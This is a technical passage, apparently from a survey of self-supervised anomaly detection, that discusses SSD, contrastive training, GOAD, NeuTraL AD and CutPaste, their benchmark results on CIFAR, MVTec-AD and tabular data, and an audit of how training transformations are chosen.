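Scaling every vector to length 1 discards its length, which in CSI was a better anomaly score than similarity. But CSI measures length after the projection head, and SSD uses features from before it, so length may be less informative in SSD. The scaling also has an advantage, since *Mahalanobis++* later found that Mahalanobis scores perform very differently across ImageNet models and that scaling the features to unit length largely fixes this.

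### Why one cluster was enough

In its general form, SSD divides the training features into clusters, gives each its own mean and covariance, and scores each input by its distance to the nearest cluster. Sehwag and colleagues found that one cluster was sufficient for CIFAR-10, even though the dataset has ten classes. The example results in their released code also use a single cluster.

This makes sense because the contrastive loss treats every image as its own class, pushing the features of two dog images apart just as it does those of a dog and a truck. The loss does not reward forming ten compact groups, so dividing the features into ten may not match any real structure.

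Smaller clusters also make the covariance harder to estimate. A standard ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 features, so their covariance matrix contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers. With a single cluster, all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can be used to estimate them, while each of ten equal clusters would have only 5,000.

A single cluster describes the normal data very coarsely. It can include regions between the known classes where no training image lies, and an anomaly that falls there will look normal. This matters most for anomalies that share many features with the known classes.

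### Results without labels

Sehwag and colleagues compared SSD with a network trained to predict rotations, in the unlabelled multi-class setting:

| Training data | Anomalies | Rotation prediction | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Mean | | 80.9% | 88.7% |

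The paper describes the improvement as 9.6%, which is relative to the rotation result. The difference in mean AUROC is 7.8 points.

Almost all of the improvement comes from the two near-OOD pairs. Both methods detect house numbers easily, but rotation prediction performs at chance when the training data are CIFAR-100 and the anomalies are CIFAR-10, presumably because a network that can tell which way up 100 kinds of object are can do the same for cats and trucks. SSD reaches 69.6% on this pair, which is much better but still weak. When trained on CIFAR-10, SSD reaches 90.6% against CIFAR-100, but it still makes many errors. In a rerun with the released code, its FPR95 was 50.8% for CIFAR-100, compared with 2.1% for house numbers.

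Without labels, CSI scored 89.2% on the same CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pair, slightly below SSD. CSI used a smaller network, so the comparison doesn't prove that SSD is better, but it shows that rotations aren't essential for a good result with varied training data.

With a single normal class, the ranking is reversed. On one-class CIFAR-10, SSD reaches 90.0% and CSI 94.3%. Tack and colleagues got 87.9% with plain SimCLR and their own score, so changing the score seems to help less here than training with rotated copies.

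### Comparison with supervised features, and the ImageNet results

Sehwag and colleagues also compared SSD's features with those of a network trained on class labels. Their main table covers 23 pairs of training data and anomalies. SSD does better on 15, the supervised network does better on 5, and they tie on 3. The paper's text reports only 16 pairs, with SSD doing better on 56% of them, but either count supports the claim that contrastive features can compete with supervised ones on these tests.

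The results for networks trained on ImageNet are much less consistent. In the main table, SSD has an AUROC of 95.4% on texture photographs, compared with 85.1% for the supervised network. On ImageNet-O, SSD scores 45.2%, which is worse than guessing, and the supervised network scores 75.5%.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet-O, a dataset designed to be difficult. The researchers removed the ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-22K and ran a ResNet-50 classifier on the remaining images. They kept the images that the classifier confidently assigned to one of its known classes, then selected 2,000 clear examples by hand. One anomaly is a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles the triceratops in ImageNet-1K. Because normal images and anomalies come from the same larger collection, a detector can't rely on differences in how the two datasets were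 made, as it often can when the anomalies are textures or house numbers.

However, the appendix to *SSD* prints the texture results the other way round, with 85.4% for SSD and 95.4% for the supervised network, so it is unclear which features did better on textures. The ImageNet-O results appear only in the main table, so we can't check them this way, and they may be in the wrong columns too. Swapping just these two results would leave the count at 15 wins for SSD and 5 for the supervised network.

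The way ImageNet-O was built gives some reason to doubt the published order. Its images were selected because a supervised ResNet-50 gave them confident but wrong predictions, so one would expect supervised features to be at a disadvantage. But an image can receive a confident prediction while its features lie far from the training data, so the published order could still be right. Either way, one of the two types of feature scored below 50% on photographs of unfamiliar objects, so good results on small images don't guarantee good results on ImageNet.

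### Adding labels or a few known outliers

If the training images have labels, a version called SSD+ replaces SimCLR's loss with a supervised contrastive loss, which treats images of the same class as positives. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, this raises the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 69.6% to 72.1%. The paper's headline result for SSD+ on this pair, 78.3%, uses softmax confidence instead, so most of the 8.7-point improvement over SSD comes from changing the score.

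Another version uses one to five known outliers from each class of anomaly. It computes a second mean and covariance from their features, and subtracts the distance to the outliers from the distance to the normal images:

a(x) = (f(x) − μ_in)ᵀ Σ_in⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_in) − (f(x) − μ_out)ᵀ Σ_out⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_out).

An image scores highly if it is far from the normal data and close to the outliers. A covariance matrix estimated from so few images would be very unreliable, so the method makes several transformed copies of each outlier (ten in the code's example command) and uses an estimator that corrects for small samples.

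In the main table, one outlier per class raises AUROC by an average of 4.6 points, and five raise it by 5.4. The text of *SSD* gives smaller gains of 1.6 and 2.1 points and does not make clear why they differ from the table. In both sets of figures, going from one outlier to five adds less than a point, so most of the benefit comes from the first outlier.

When CIFAR-100 provides the anomalies, one to five images per class adds up to 100 to 500. More importantly, these images come from the same classes that the detector has to find. Outlier exposure uses unrelated outliers, which is a harder and usually more realistic test. This version of SSD suits cases where some examples of the expected anomalies already exist, such as photographs of a known defect.

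### Contrastive training for labelled classifiers

Shortly before CSI, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues at Google and DeepMind (2020) combined contrastive training with a distance score for classifiers trained with labels. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they argue that an ordinary classifier learns only what it needs to separate its classes. In their example, each point has two coordinates, and the first alone separates the two classes. A classifier can ignore the second coordinate, and will then miss any anomaly that differs only there. Contrastive training has to distinguish individual points, so it preserves both coordinates. In their simulation, it raised AUROC from 67% to 100%.

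They first train their network with the contrastive loss alone for a long time, then with the contrastive and classification losses together. They also use label smoothing, which sets the classifier's target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. This stops the classifier from pushing features ever further apart to increase its confidence, which keeps each class's features tightly grouped.

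Unlike SSD, the detector fits a separate Gaussian distribution to each class c. With the sign reversed so that higher means more anomalous, its score is

a(x) = min_c [ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) + log((2π)ⁿ det Σ_c) ],

where n is the number of features, and f(x) here is not scaled to length 1. The first term is the Mahalanobis score for class c. The second accounts for how widely the class spreads, because a broad distribution is less dense at its centre than a narrow one. Separate distributions make more sense here than in SSD, since the labels and the smoothing create compact classes.

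Winkens and colleagues tested the contribution of each part on the same architecture:

| Training | CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as anomalies | CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as anomalies | CIFAR-10, with house numbers as anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 63.9% | 81.1% | 96.7% |
| With label smoothing | 74.1% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| With contrastive training | 72.1% | 90.9% | 98.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 92.9% | 99.5% |

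Label smoothing helps about as much as contrastive training and adds almost no computation. When contrastive training is added to label smoothing, it gains 4.2 points on the hardest pair, 2.1 on the second and 0.3 on house numbers. These gains are much smaller than its gains over the first row.

The baseline, a distance score with ordinary training, is also weak on the hardest pair. It scores 63.9%, while the same paper lists a published result of 77.1% for plain softmax confidence, only 1.2 points below the full method. The networks differ, so this comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that a distance score needs carefully trained features just to match softmax confidence. The full method has a clearer advantage when CIFAR-10 is the training data. It scores 92.9% against CIFAR-100, compared with 86.4% for softmax confidence and 90.9% for rotation prediction, and almost equals the 93.3%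 of outlier exposure.

Contrastive training helped most with anomalies that resemble the known classes. It raised AUROC by 18 points on the CIFAR-100 images closest to CIFAR-10. Leopards, for example, look somewhat like CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, and without contrastive training the detector did worse than chance on them. Pickup trucks and buses remained difficult. The network had trained on cars and trucks, and it placed some of the new vehicles closer to these classes than almost any CIFAR-10 test image was. Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive training can't guarantee that a network learns every feature needed to recognise a near-OOD class.

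### When spreading features out does harm

Pushing images apart helps a labelled classifier because the classification loss still keeps each class together. With one normal class and no other loss, nothing counteracts the push. This conflicts with the aim of one-class detectors such as Deep SVDD, which is to keep normal images together. Sohn and colleagues argue that the push can spread the normal vectors so evenly that every anomaly has some of them nearby.

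To test this, they trained networks on one-class CIFAR-10 with batches of 8 to 512 images and measured how evenly the vectors were spread. Larger batches spread them more evenly, and with large batches the output of the projection head detected anomalies only slightly better than chance. Batches of fewer than 16 images spread the vectors less evenly but also produced less useful features. A batch size of 32 worked best, although contrastive learning for ordinary classification usually benefits from much larger batches. Batch size affects training in other ways too, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that the even spread causes the problem. However, adding rotated copies also made the spread less even, and it improved detection considerably.

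The same experiment helps explain why SSD works at all. The loss acts directly on the output of the projection head, and the features just before the head were much better than that output for detecting anomalies. A deeper head improved these earlier features but worsened its own output. SSD uses the features from before the head, so it avoids the worst of the effect.

Sohn and colleagues use the same two-stage design as SSD, training the features first and fitting a simple detector afterwards. Their detectors are a one-class SVM and a kernel density estimate. Up to constants, the density estimate gives the anomaly score

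a(x) = −log Σ_m exp(−γ ‖f(x) − f(x_m)‖²),

where x_m runs over the training images and γ controls how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. SSD summarises the training data by one mean and covariance, while this score can follow a more irregular shape because it uses every training image.

The table compares their networks' average results on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 superclasses, Fashion-MNIST, CatsVsDogs and the faces with and without glasses, weighted by the number of classes. It also compares their results on the defect dataset MVTec-AD.

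| Training and score | Five one-class datasets | MVTec-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, scored by its own classifier | 83.1% | 71.0% |
| Rotation, with density estimate | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| Rotation with a projection head, with density estimate | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| Contrastive, with density estimate | 86.8% | 80.2% |
| Contrastive with rotated copies, with density estimate | 89.8% | 86.5% |

Rotation prediction does better than plain contrastive learning on both averages when it has the same density estimate and a projection head. SSD found almost the opposite, with contrastive features ahead by 7.8 points. The difference fits the argument about uneven spreading, since SSD trained on many classes and Sohn and colleagues trained on one. But the two studies also scored the rotation networks differently, and a rotation network's own classifier makes poor use of the network's features.

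Contrastive and rotation features performed very differently on the face images, which the averages don't show. Plain contrastive features detected glasses with an AUROC of 84.6%, compared with 69.5% for rotation features trained with a projection head. Glasses help to tell one face from another, so the contrastive task is more relevant to detecting glasses than rotation prediction is.

Rotated copies improved contrastive learning on all five datasets. But as *No Shifted Augmentations* (2023) points out, they rely on normal images looking different after rotation, and the textures in Tack and colleagues' experiment looked the same.

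All these experiments assume that the training images are normal. Sohn and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 data in which 0.5% to 10% of the images were outliers. Detection got worse as the proportion grew, and rotation prediction was slightly more robust than contrastive learning at high proportions. But when they trained the features on the mixed data and fitted the detector to as few as 50 clean images, contrastive features did better. The outliers in the training data even helped, because the contrastive loss taught the network to tell them from normal images. Tack and colleagues had found that adding outliers as negatives made CSI worse, so this benefit may depend on the method or on the number of outliers.

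A defect such as a scratch may cover only a tiny part of a photograph, so detecting defects requires using the features differently. For MVTec-AD, Sohn and colleagues trained on patches of 32 by 32 pixels. At test time, they scored a patch at every fourth pixel of a 256 by 256 image, 3,249 patches in all, and used the highest anomaly score as the score for the whole image. The patch scores also form a map of where the defect is. Rotation prediction with a projection head located defects better than contrastive learning with rotated copies, with a pixel-level AUROC of 93.0% against 90.4%, but the two were practically equal at detecting whether an image contained a defect.

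## GOAD and CutPaste: tasks for tables and manufacturing defects

Rotation prediction needs data with a right way up, which a table of measurements doesn't have. A patient's record might list age, heart rate and blood pressure, but the order of the columns is arbitrary. A program can rotate a photograph of a metal part, but a scratch doesn't change which way up the part is. A network may therefore recognise the rotation of a scratched part as easily as that of a perfect one, just as it did for faces with and without glasses. Researchers replaced rotation with other auxiliary tasks, using random arithmetic for tables and small edits for photographs of manufactured parts.

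### GOAD: random transformations of a record

Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, proposed GOAD, which treats each record as a vector x and applies M affine transformations to it:

T_m(x) = W_m x + b_m.

Each number in the result is a weighted sum of all the measurements, plus a constant. A quarter turn of an image is a special case, because it only moves pixel values to new positions. Bergman and Hoshen drew the weights at random and set the constants to zero.

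A network f then learns to tell the transformations apart. Golan and El-Yaniv had used an ordinary classifier for this, but Bergman and Hoshen point out that its outputs are only reliable for data like the training data. On an anomaly, it may happen to be confident about the correct transformation. GOAD instead gives each transformation a centre c_m, the average of f(T_m(x)) over the normal training records. The loss for one transformed record is

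max(0, ‖f(T_m(x)) − c_m‖² + s − min_{k≠m} ‖f(T_m(x)) − c_k‖²).

This is zero once the squared distance to the correct centre is at least the margin s smaller than the squared distance to any other centre. Salehi and colleagues describe GOAD as combining Golan and El-Yaniv's method with Deep SVDD, which uses a single centre.

At test time, the detector turns the distances into a probability for the correct transformation,

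P_m(x) = [exp(−‖f(T_m(x)) − c_m‖²) + ε] / [Σ_k exp(−‖f(T_m(x)) − c_k‖²) + Mε],

and the anomaly score is a(x) = −Σ_m log P_m(x). The small constant ε matters when a record lands far from every centre. All the exponentials are then close to zero, and the probability approaches 1/M.

Suppose each record has two measurements and the normal records average (2, 1). For simplicity, let f leave its input unchanged and use two transformations. The first leaves (a, b) as it is, and the second turns it into (a − 2b, a + b), so the centres are (2, 1) and (0, 3). With ε = 0.001, a normal record and an anomaly give these results:

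| Record | Transformed record | Squared distance to correct centre | Squared distance to other centre | P_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (2.2, 1.1), first | (2.2, 1.1) | 0.05 | 8.45 | 0.999 |
| Normal (2.2, 1.1), second | (0, 3.3) | 0.09 | 9.29 | 0.999 |
| Anomaly (1, 2), first | (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.500 |
| Anomaly (1, 2), second | (−3, 3) | 9 | 29 | 0.529 |

The normal record scores 0.002 and the anomaly 1.33. The anomaly's second version is far from both centres but much further from the wrong one. Without ε, the detector would assign that version's correct transformation a probability close to 1, and the anomaly's score would drop to 0.69.

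Random matrices did poorly on images because they scramble the neighbouring pixels that convolutional networks rely on. So GOAD used Golan and El-Yaniv's geometric transformations to reach 88.2% on one-class CIFAR-10.

### GOAD's results on medical and network data

Bergman and Hoshen tested GOAD on four tabular datasets. Arrhythmia has 274 measurements per patient, and the rarest heart conditions are the anomalies. Thyroid has six measurements per patient, and the anomalies are patients with an overactive thyroid. KDD contains connections recorded on a simulated US Air Force network. Attacks make up about 80% of it, so the benchmark treats attacks as normal and ordinary traffic as anomalous. KDDRev removes most of the attacks and treats the remaining ones as anomalies.

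The metric is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are anomalies) and recall (the share of anomalies that the detector flags). Bergman and Hoshen set the threshold so that the detector flags exactly as many records as there are anomalies, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. In practice, the number of anomalies would be unknown. About a third of the test records in each network dataset are anomalies, so flagging that many records at random would score about 33%.

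| Detector | Arrhythmia | Thyroid | KDD | KDDRev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 45.8% | 38.9% | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| Local outlier factor | 50.0% | 52.7% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| DAGMM (density of autoencoder codes) | 49.8% | 47.8% | 93.7% | 93.8% |
| Ensemble of autoencoders | 51.5% | 75.0% | 92.7% | 95.9% |
| GOAD | 52.0% | 74.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Isolation forest | 57.4% | 46.9% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
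| Deep SVDD | 53.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% | 98.6% |

The last two rows come from *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2021) and make GOAD look less impressive. GOAD clearly beat its original baselines on the network data and roughly tied with the autoencoders on the medical data. But an isolation forest, which separates records by random splits and needs no neural network, beats GOAD by 5.4 points on Arrhythmia, and Deep SVDD is slightly better on KDD.

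The medical datasets are also too small to show much benefit from deep learning. Bergman and Hoshen got their best results on them with a linear model trained for one pass over the data, and the scores varied so much between runs that the two averaged them over 500 runs.

The centres may not help on tables. In Bergman and Hoshen's own tests, an ordinary softmax classifier did better on KDD, about equally well on the medical datasets and worse on KDDRev. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) reimplemented GOAD and found the distances unnecessary, since an ordinary classifier performed similarly or slightly worse.

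GOAD's sensitivity to its settings is a bigger practical problem. *Beyond Individual Input for Deep Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data* (2023) ran it on about 20 datasets with each of three configurations, named after the Thyroid, KDDRev and KDD datasets. On Thyroid, F1 was 72.5% with the Thyroid configuration but 17.2% and 32.9% with the others. On Vowels, the Thyroid configuration was the worst, at 31.1% against 78.6% and 72.6%. Without labelled anomalies, a user has no obvious way to choose a configuration.

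Bergman and Hoshen also claim that random transformations make the detector harder to fool. They assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and the normal training data, and who alters anomalies slightly to make them look normal. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks A and B on the same eight geometric transformations and network C on eight others, then designed the alterations to fool A. The alterations raised A's accuracy at recognising the transformations by 12.8%, B's by 5.0% and C's by 3%. On KDD, the increases were 3.7%, 1.3% and 0.2%.

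This supports the claim only modestly. On CIFAR-10, using a different network gave most of the protection, even when the transformations stayed the same. An attacker who expected random transformations could design alterations to work against many sets of them at once. The reported results also don't include how many altered anomalies escaped detection.

### NeuTraL AD: learning the transformations

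Random matrices do not depend on what the measurements mean. NeuTraL AD, a method by Qiu and colleagues, replaces them with K small networks that learn the transformations T_1 to T_K together with an encoder f. Because the transformations define the task, learning them can make the task too easy.

If the task is to recognise the transformation, each T_k can output a fixed code whatever the input, which makes recognition perfect for both normal records and anomalies. If the task is to match two views of the same record, as in SimCLR, every T_k can leave the record unchanged, so the two views match exactly. In both cases the loss contains no information about whether a record is normal.

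Qiu and colleagues therefore require each view to resemble the original record but differ from the other views. Write x_k for T_k(x), and h(u, v) for exp(sim(f(u), f(v))/τ), with the same cosine similarity and temperature as in SimCLR. The loss for a record, which is also its anomaly score, is

a(x) = −Σ_k log [ h(x_k, x) / (h(x_k, x) + Σ_{l≠k} h(x_k, x_l)) ].

If every transformation leaves the record unchanged, all the similarities equal 1 and each fraction is only 1/K. Fixed codes also give a poor loss, because the numerator is larger for views that resemble the original. Qiu and colleagues prove that neither of these trivial solutions minimises the loss.

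But the proof doesn't rule out every trivial solution. The loss compares a record only with its own views, so a network that mapped every record to the same well-spaced set of vectors could also reach the minimum. The networks in the experiments have no bias terms, which makes constant outputs harder to learn. In practice, the transformations did seem to depend on the data. On recordings of spoken digits, for example, the learned transformations masked different frequency bands.

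Qiu and colleagues tested NeuTraL AD on five time-series datasets, treating each class as normal in turn. They compared it with GOAD, with a classifier that recognises transformations they designed by hand, and with eight other detectors. The figures are mean AUROC.

| Time series | GOAD | Hand-designed transformations | Best other detector | NeuTraL AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Arabic digits | 94.7% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
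| Naval aviation hand signals | 87.1% | 78.4% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Handwritten characters | 97.7% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Movements, including mimed seizures | 76.7% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 92.6% |
| Racket sports | 79.9% | 87.7% | 84.7% | 86.5% |

NeuTraL AD's largest gain is on the movement data, where healthy volunteers walked, ran, sawed or imitated an epileptic seizure. Qiu and colleagues report a gain of 10 points in the paper's introduction, compared with a detector that scored 82.6%. Another detector in their table scored 85.8%, which reduces the gain to 6.8 points. The comparison also somewhat favours NeuTraL AD, because they used 10% of the test set to choose the form of its transformations.

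NeuTraL AD performed worse when the normal data were more varied. When all classes but one counted as normal, it scored 85.1% on spoken digits and 87.4% on characters. The local outlier factor, a classical nearest-neighbour method, scored 93.1% and 90.3%.

NeuTraL AD had the best F1 score on all four tabular datasets, with 60.3% on Arrhythmia, 76.8% on Thyroid, 99.3% on KDD and 99.1% on KDDRev. It used 11 transformations, while GOAD used 64 on KDD and 256 on the other datasets. Most of the margins are small. The clearest improvement was on Arrhythmia, where NeuTraL AD scored 8.3 points higher than GOAD and 2.9 higher than the isolation forest.

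### CutPaste: spotting a pasted patch

For photographs of parts, the auxiliary task has to make the network sensitive to small local faults. *CutPaste* (Li, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to tell edited images from unedited ones. To make an edited image, it cuts a small rectangle from a normal image, sometimes rotates it or changes its colours, and pastes it back at a random place.

A variant called CutPaste-Scar pastes a long, thin strip that looks somewhat like a scratch. The best version combines both edits in a three-way task, in which the network classifies each image as normal, containing a pasted patch or containing a pasted strip. The detector's anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of the network's features, as in SSD, rather than the output of this classification.

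Li and colleagues tested the method on MVTec-AD, the standard dataset for industrial defects. It covers ten kinds of object, such as screws, pills and transistors, and five textures, such as carpet and leather. According to *Multi-AD* (2026), it has 5,354 images and 73 types of defect. *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that 1,258 of the images contain a defect. Each category has only 60 to 391 training images, all normal, and Li and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each category. The table gives the mean AUROC for deciding whether a whole image contains a defect.

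| Training task | Textures | Objects | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 62.3% | 78.6% | 73.1% |
| Cutout (a blank rectangle) | 64.9% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| Scar (a strip of random colour) | 92.5% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| CutPaste | 91.7% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| CutPaste-Scar | 95.7% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| Three-way CutPaste | 97.0% | 94.3% | 95.2% |

Rotation prediction did worst on categories where orientation is least informative. It scored 29.7% on carpet and 35.8% on screws, which lie at various angles in the photographs, while three-way CutPaste scored 93.1% and 86.3%. But rotation prediction was slightly better on toothbrushes (99.1% against 98.3%) and clearly better on cables (85.3% against 80.6%).

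The 22-point gap in the averages overstates the difference between the tasks, because Li and colleagues applied rotation prediction to whole images, where a small defect has less influence on the features. Sohn and colleagues had already reached 86.3% with rotation prediction on small patches, about nine points below CutPaste.

### Normality or an imitation of the defect

CutPaste could work because the network learns what normal surfaces look like, or because the pasted patches resemble the defects in the test. Li and colleagues argue mainly for the first explanation. When they mapped the network's features in two dimensions, real defects were separate from normal images, even though they fell in a different region from the pasted patches.

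The CutPaste paper also tests the network on artificial defects, including digits, ellipses and hearts filled with random colours or pieces of natural photographs. Three-way CutPaste detected these with an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 81.5% for Cutout. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the artificial defects, like CutPaste's training examples, are patches placed on a normal image.

Filling the rectangles with grey gave 71.3%, with random colours 76.1%, and with pieces of the same image 90.9%. The network can spot a grey rectangle by colour alone, but to spot a piece of the same carpet it has to learn how the pattern normally continues, which is useful for detecting defects.

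Yet the shape of the edit also matters, as one would expect if imitation helps. Large patches gave 67.9% on carpet and thin strips gave 94.6%, but on cables patches gave 87.1% and strips 78.8%. Li and colleagues took the strip from an earlier attempt at MVTec-AD, so they designed the task with some knowledge of the expected defects.

CutPaste also does poorly at recognising unfamiliar kinds of object. On one-class CIFAR-10, it scored 69.4%, while rotation prediction scored 91.3%. A network that had learned everything about normal horses would notice a truck, but CutPaste seems to teach only how the parts of a surface fit together. The choice of edit determines which aspects of normality the network learns, so learning normality is hard to separate from imitating defects. Later researchers studied the match between tasks and anomalies more broadly.

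### Where these methods stand in 2026

CutPaste is no longer competitive on MVTec-AD, where the leading detectors all use pretrained features. In 2021, Li and colleagues had already found that a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 94.5% without any training on the parts, almost as high as CutPaste. Training it further with CutPaste raised the score to 96.6%.

In October 2025, Guo, Lu and colleagues reported in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* that a single model reached 99.9% across all 15 categories. The model learns to reconstruct pretrained features of normal images, and it still scored 98.7% with only eight normal images per category. They criticise CutPaste and similar methods for depending heavily on how well the artificial defects match real ones. *SubspaceAD* (2026) reports 99.2% for its own method and 99.5% for AnomalyDINO. Both methods leave the pretrained network unchanged and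 only model its features.

A detector can come close to CutPaste even without pretraining. In November 2026, Yi, Kim and colleagues scored 92.9% on MVTec-AD with an untrained network whose weights were random (*How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*). Their detector fits a separate mean and covariance to the features at each position in the image, then measures Mahalanobis distances. It beats both results for rotation prediction and comes within 2.3 points of CutPaste, so careful scoring at each position can achieve much of what the auxiliary task was meant to provide. On VisA, a harder industrial dataset, it scored 87.3%, compared with 98.2% for SubspaceAD.

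The evidence on tables is less clear. In *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors on 34 datasets, and none was best on all of them. DRL, a neural method that builds each normal record's features from a fixed set of vectors, was the strongest on average. Its AUROC was 85.2%, compared with 76.6% for a nearest-neighbour method.

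Yi and colleagues also ran an untrained network on 47 tabular datasets. Its average of 86.4% was the highest of 15 detectors, though not significantly better than the best trained ones. The comparison leaves out GOAD and NeuTraL AD, so it doesn't show how they now rank, but the untrained network is a baseline that GOAD lacked in 2020. GOAD also begins by multiplying each record by random matrices, so comparing it directly with the untrained network would show how much GOAD's training adds.

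## An audit of how transformations are chosen

In Li and colleagues' tests, rotation prediction did far better than CutPaste on one-class CIFAR-10 and far worse on MVTec-AD. A researcher with a few example anomalies could try both tasks and keep the better one, but no such examples are available when the training data is all normal. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, argue that researchers often use hindsight to pick a transformation that suits the test anomalies, which creates what the paper's subtitle calls an "illusion of success". To find out how much the choice matters, they tested 13 transformations on 420 anomaly detection tasks.

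### Nothing to tune on

In supervised learning, researchers choose settings by testing each candidate on labelled examples held out from training. Held-out normal images can't be used this way to choose a transformation, because each transformation creates a different task. A network might recognise 99% of quarter turns and only 90% of pasted patches, yet detect more anomalies after training on the patches. CSI's rule for choosing a transformation needs no anomalies, but that also means it can't account for what they will look like.

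The published work shows signs of hindsight. Golan and El-Yaniv dropped blurring and sharpening because these made detection worse, which they could only have learned by testing on anomalies. Yoo and colleagues point out that studies of outlier exposure used outliers suited to each test, taking them from 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet-22K for ImageNet.

Akoglu and Yoo (2023), in *Self-Supervision for Tackling Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, compare the practice to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. They also cite their earlier finding that published results for deep anomaly detectors are systematically higher than the average over possible settings. This gap is suggestive, but settings chosen by good judgement would also beat the average.

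### The 420 tasks

Each task had one normal class and one kind of anomaly. In 360 of them, the anomalies came from another class in the same dataset. These tasks covered every pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, house numbers (SVHN) and handwritten digits (MNIST). For the other 60, Yoo and colleagues made the anomalies by altering normal images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They blacked out a patch (CutOut), flipped the image upside down or inverted its colours.

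The 13 transformations included rotation, flips, crops, pasted patches and strips, blur, noise and colour changes. Yoo and colleagues used them to train three detectors, where T(x) is a transformed copy of a normal image x:

- A **denoising autoencoder** receives T(x) and learns to rebuild x. Its anomaly score is the error when it rebuilds an image that nobody has transformed. Without T, it is an ordinary autoencoder.
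- **DeepSAD** minimises ‖f(x) − c‖ + 1/‖f(T(x)) − c‖, which pulls the features of normal images towards a centre c and pushes those of transformed images away. The anomaly score is the squared distance from c. Without the second term, it is Deep SVDD.
- A **transformation classifier** works like Golan and El-Yaniv's and uses their simple score.

The first two have a version that uses no transformation, so the audit can show whether self-supervision helped or hurt them, but the transformation classifier has no such baseline.

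### How much the match matters

The table gives the transformation classifier's mean AUROC on CIFAR-10. The geometric mixture combines rotations, flips and shifts.

| Transformation in training | Blacked-out patches | Upside-down images | Inverted colours | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutOut | 79.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Upside-down flip | 63.9% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Colour inversion | 64.5% | 71.7% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
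| Geometric mixture | 76.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% |

For each artificial anomaly, the best training transformation was the one that had produced it, and the same was true of the other two detectors. A poor match could make a detector useless, as with the classifier trained to spot blacked-out patches, which did no better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar classes.

A transformation's settings matter as well as its type. The blacked-out patches in the test images were on average 19% as wide as the image. Training on patches up to 40% as wide as the image improved the denoising autoencoder, but training on patches at least 60% as wide made it worse than the ordinary autoencoder.

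When the anomalies were blacked-out patches, nine of the 13 transformations made the denoising autoencoder significantly worse than an ordinary autoencoder, and only CutOut and the two versions of CutPaste helped. When the anomalies were real classes, five transformations improved on Deep SVDD over the 360 class pairs and five did worse. Those that did worse included blur, colour inversion and pasted strips.

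A method can improve on average while getting worse at detecting particular anomalies. With airplanes as the normal class, training DeepSAD on rotated copies made it better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which plain Deep SVDD had detected easily. Yoo and colleagues think this is because rotated airplanes still have sky around them, so the network learns that an image with sky can be an anomaly. This would help it detect birds but make it rely less on the ground visible in pictures of trucks.

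These results show that the choice of transformation matters a great deal, but they don't measure how much of the published progress is illusory. That would require repeating the original comparisons with a transformation fixed in advance. The audit also leaves out CSI and SSD, so its evidence of harm comes from two fairly simple detectors.

### Do transformed images stand in for anomalies?

Yoo and colleagues explain their results by saying that transformed images substitute for the missing anomalies, so they help more the more closely they resemble real ones. The idea is older than rotation prediction. In the early 2000s, researchers trained classifiers to separate normal data from artificial points spread evenly over all possible inputs. With enough points, this finds the boundary of the normal data without favouring any kind of anomaly, but images have so many dimensions that it would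 take an enormous number of points. Using transformed images instead requires fewer points, but favours anomalies that look like those images.

A test with house numbers illustrates the explanation. With 6 as the normal digit and 9 as the anomaly, the ordinary autoencoder scored 54.9%, and a denoising autoencoder trained on rotated 6s scored 90.3%. The denoising autoencoder had learned to turn rotated 6s upright, so it rebuilt a 9 as something like a 6 and made a large error. A rotation classifier should catch the 9 too, because it would classify an upright 9 as a 6 turned by 180 degrees.

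The tests with artificial anomalies are weaker support than they seem. When the same transformation makes both the training copies and the anomalies, the network is practically training on the anomalies. Its success doesn't show that a transformed normal image, such as a rotated horse, is a useful stand-in for a natural anomaly, such as a truck.

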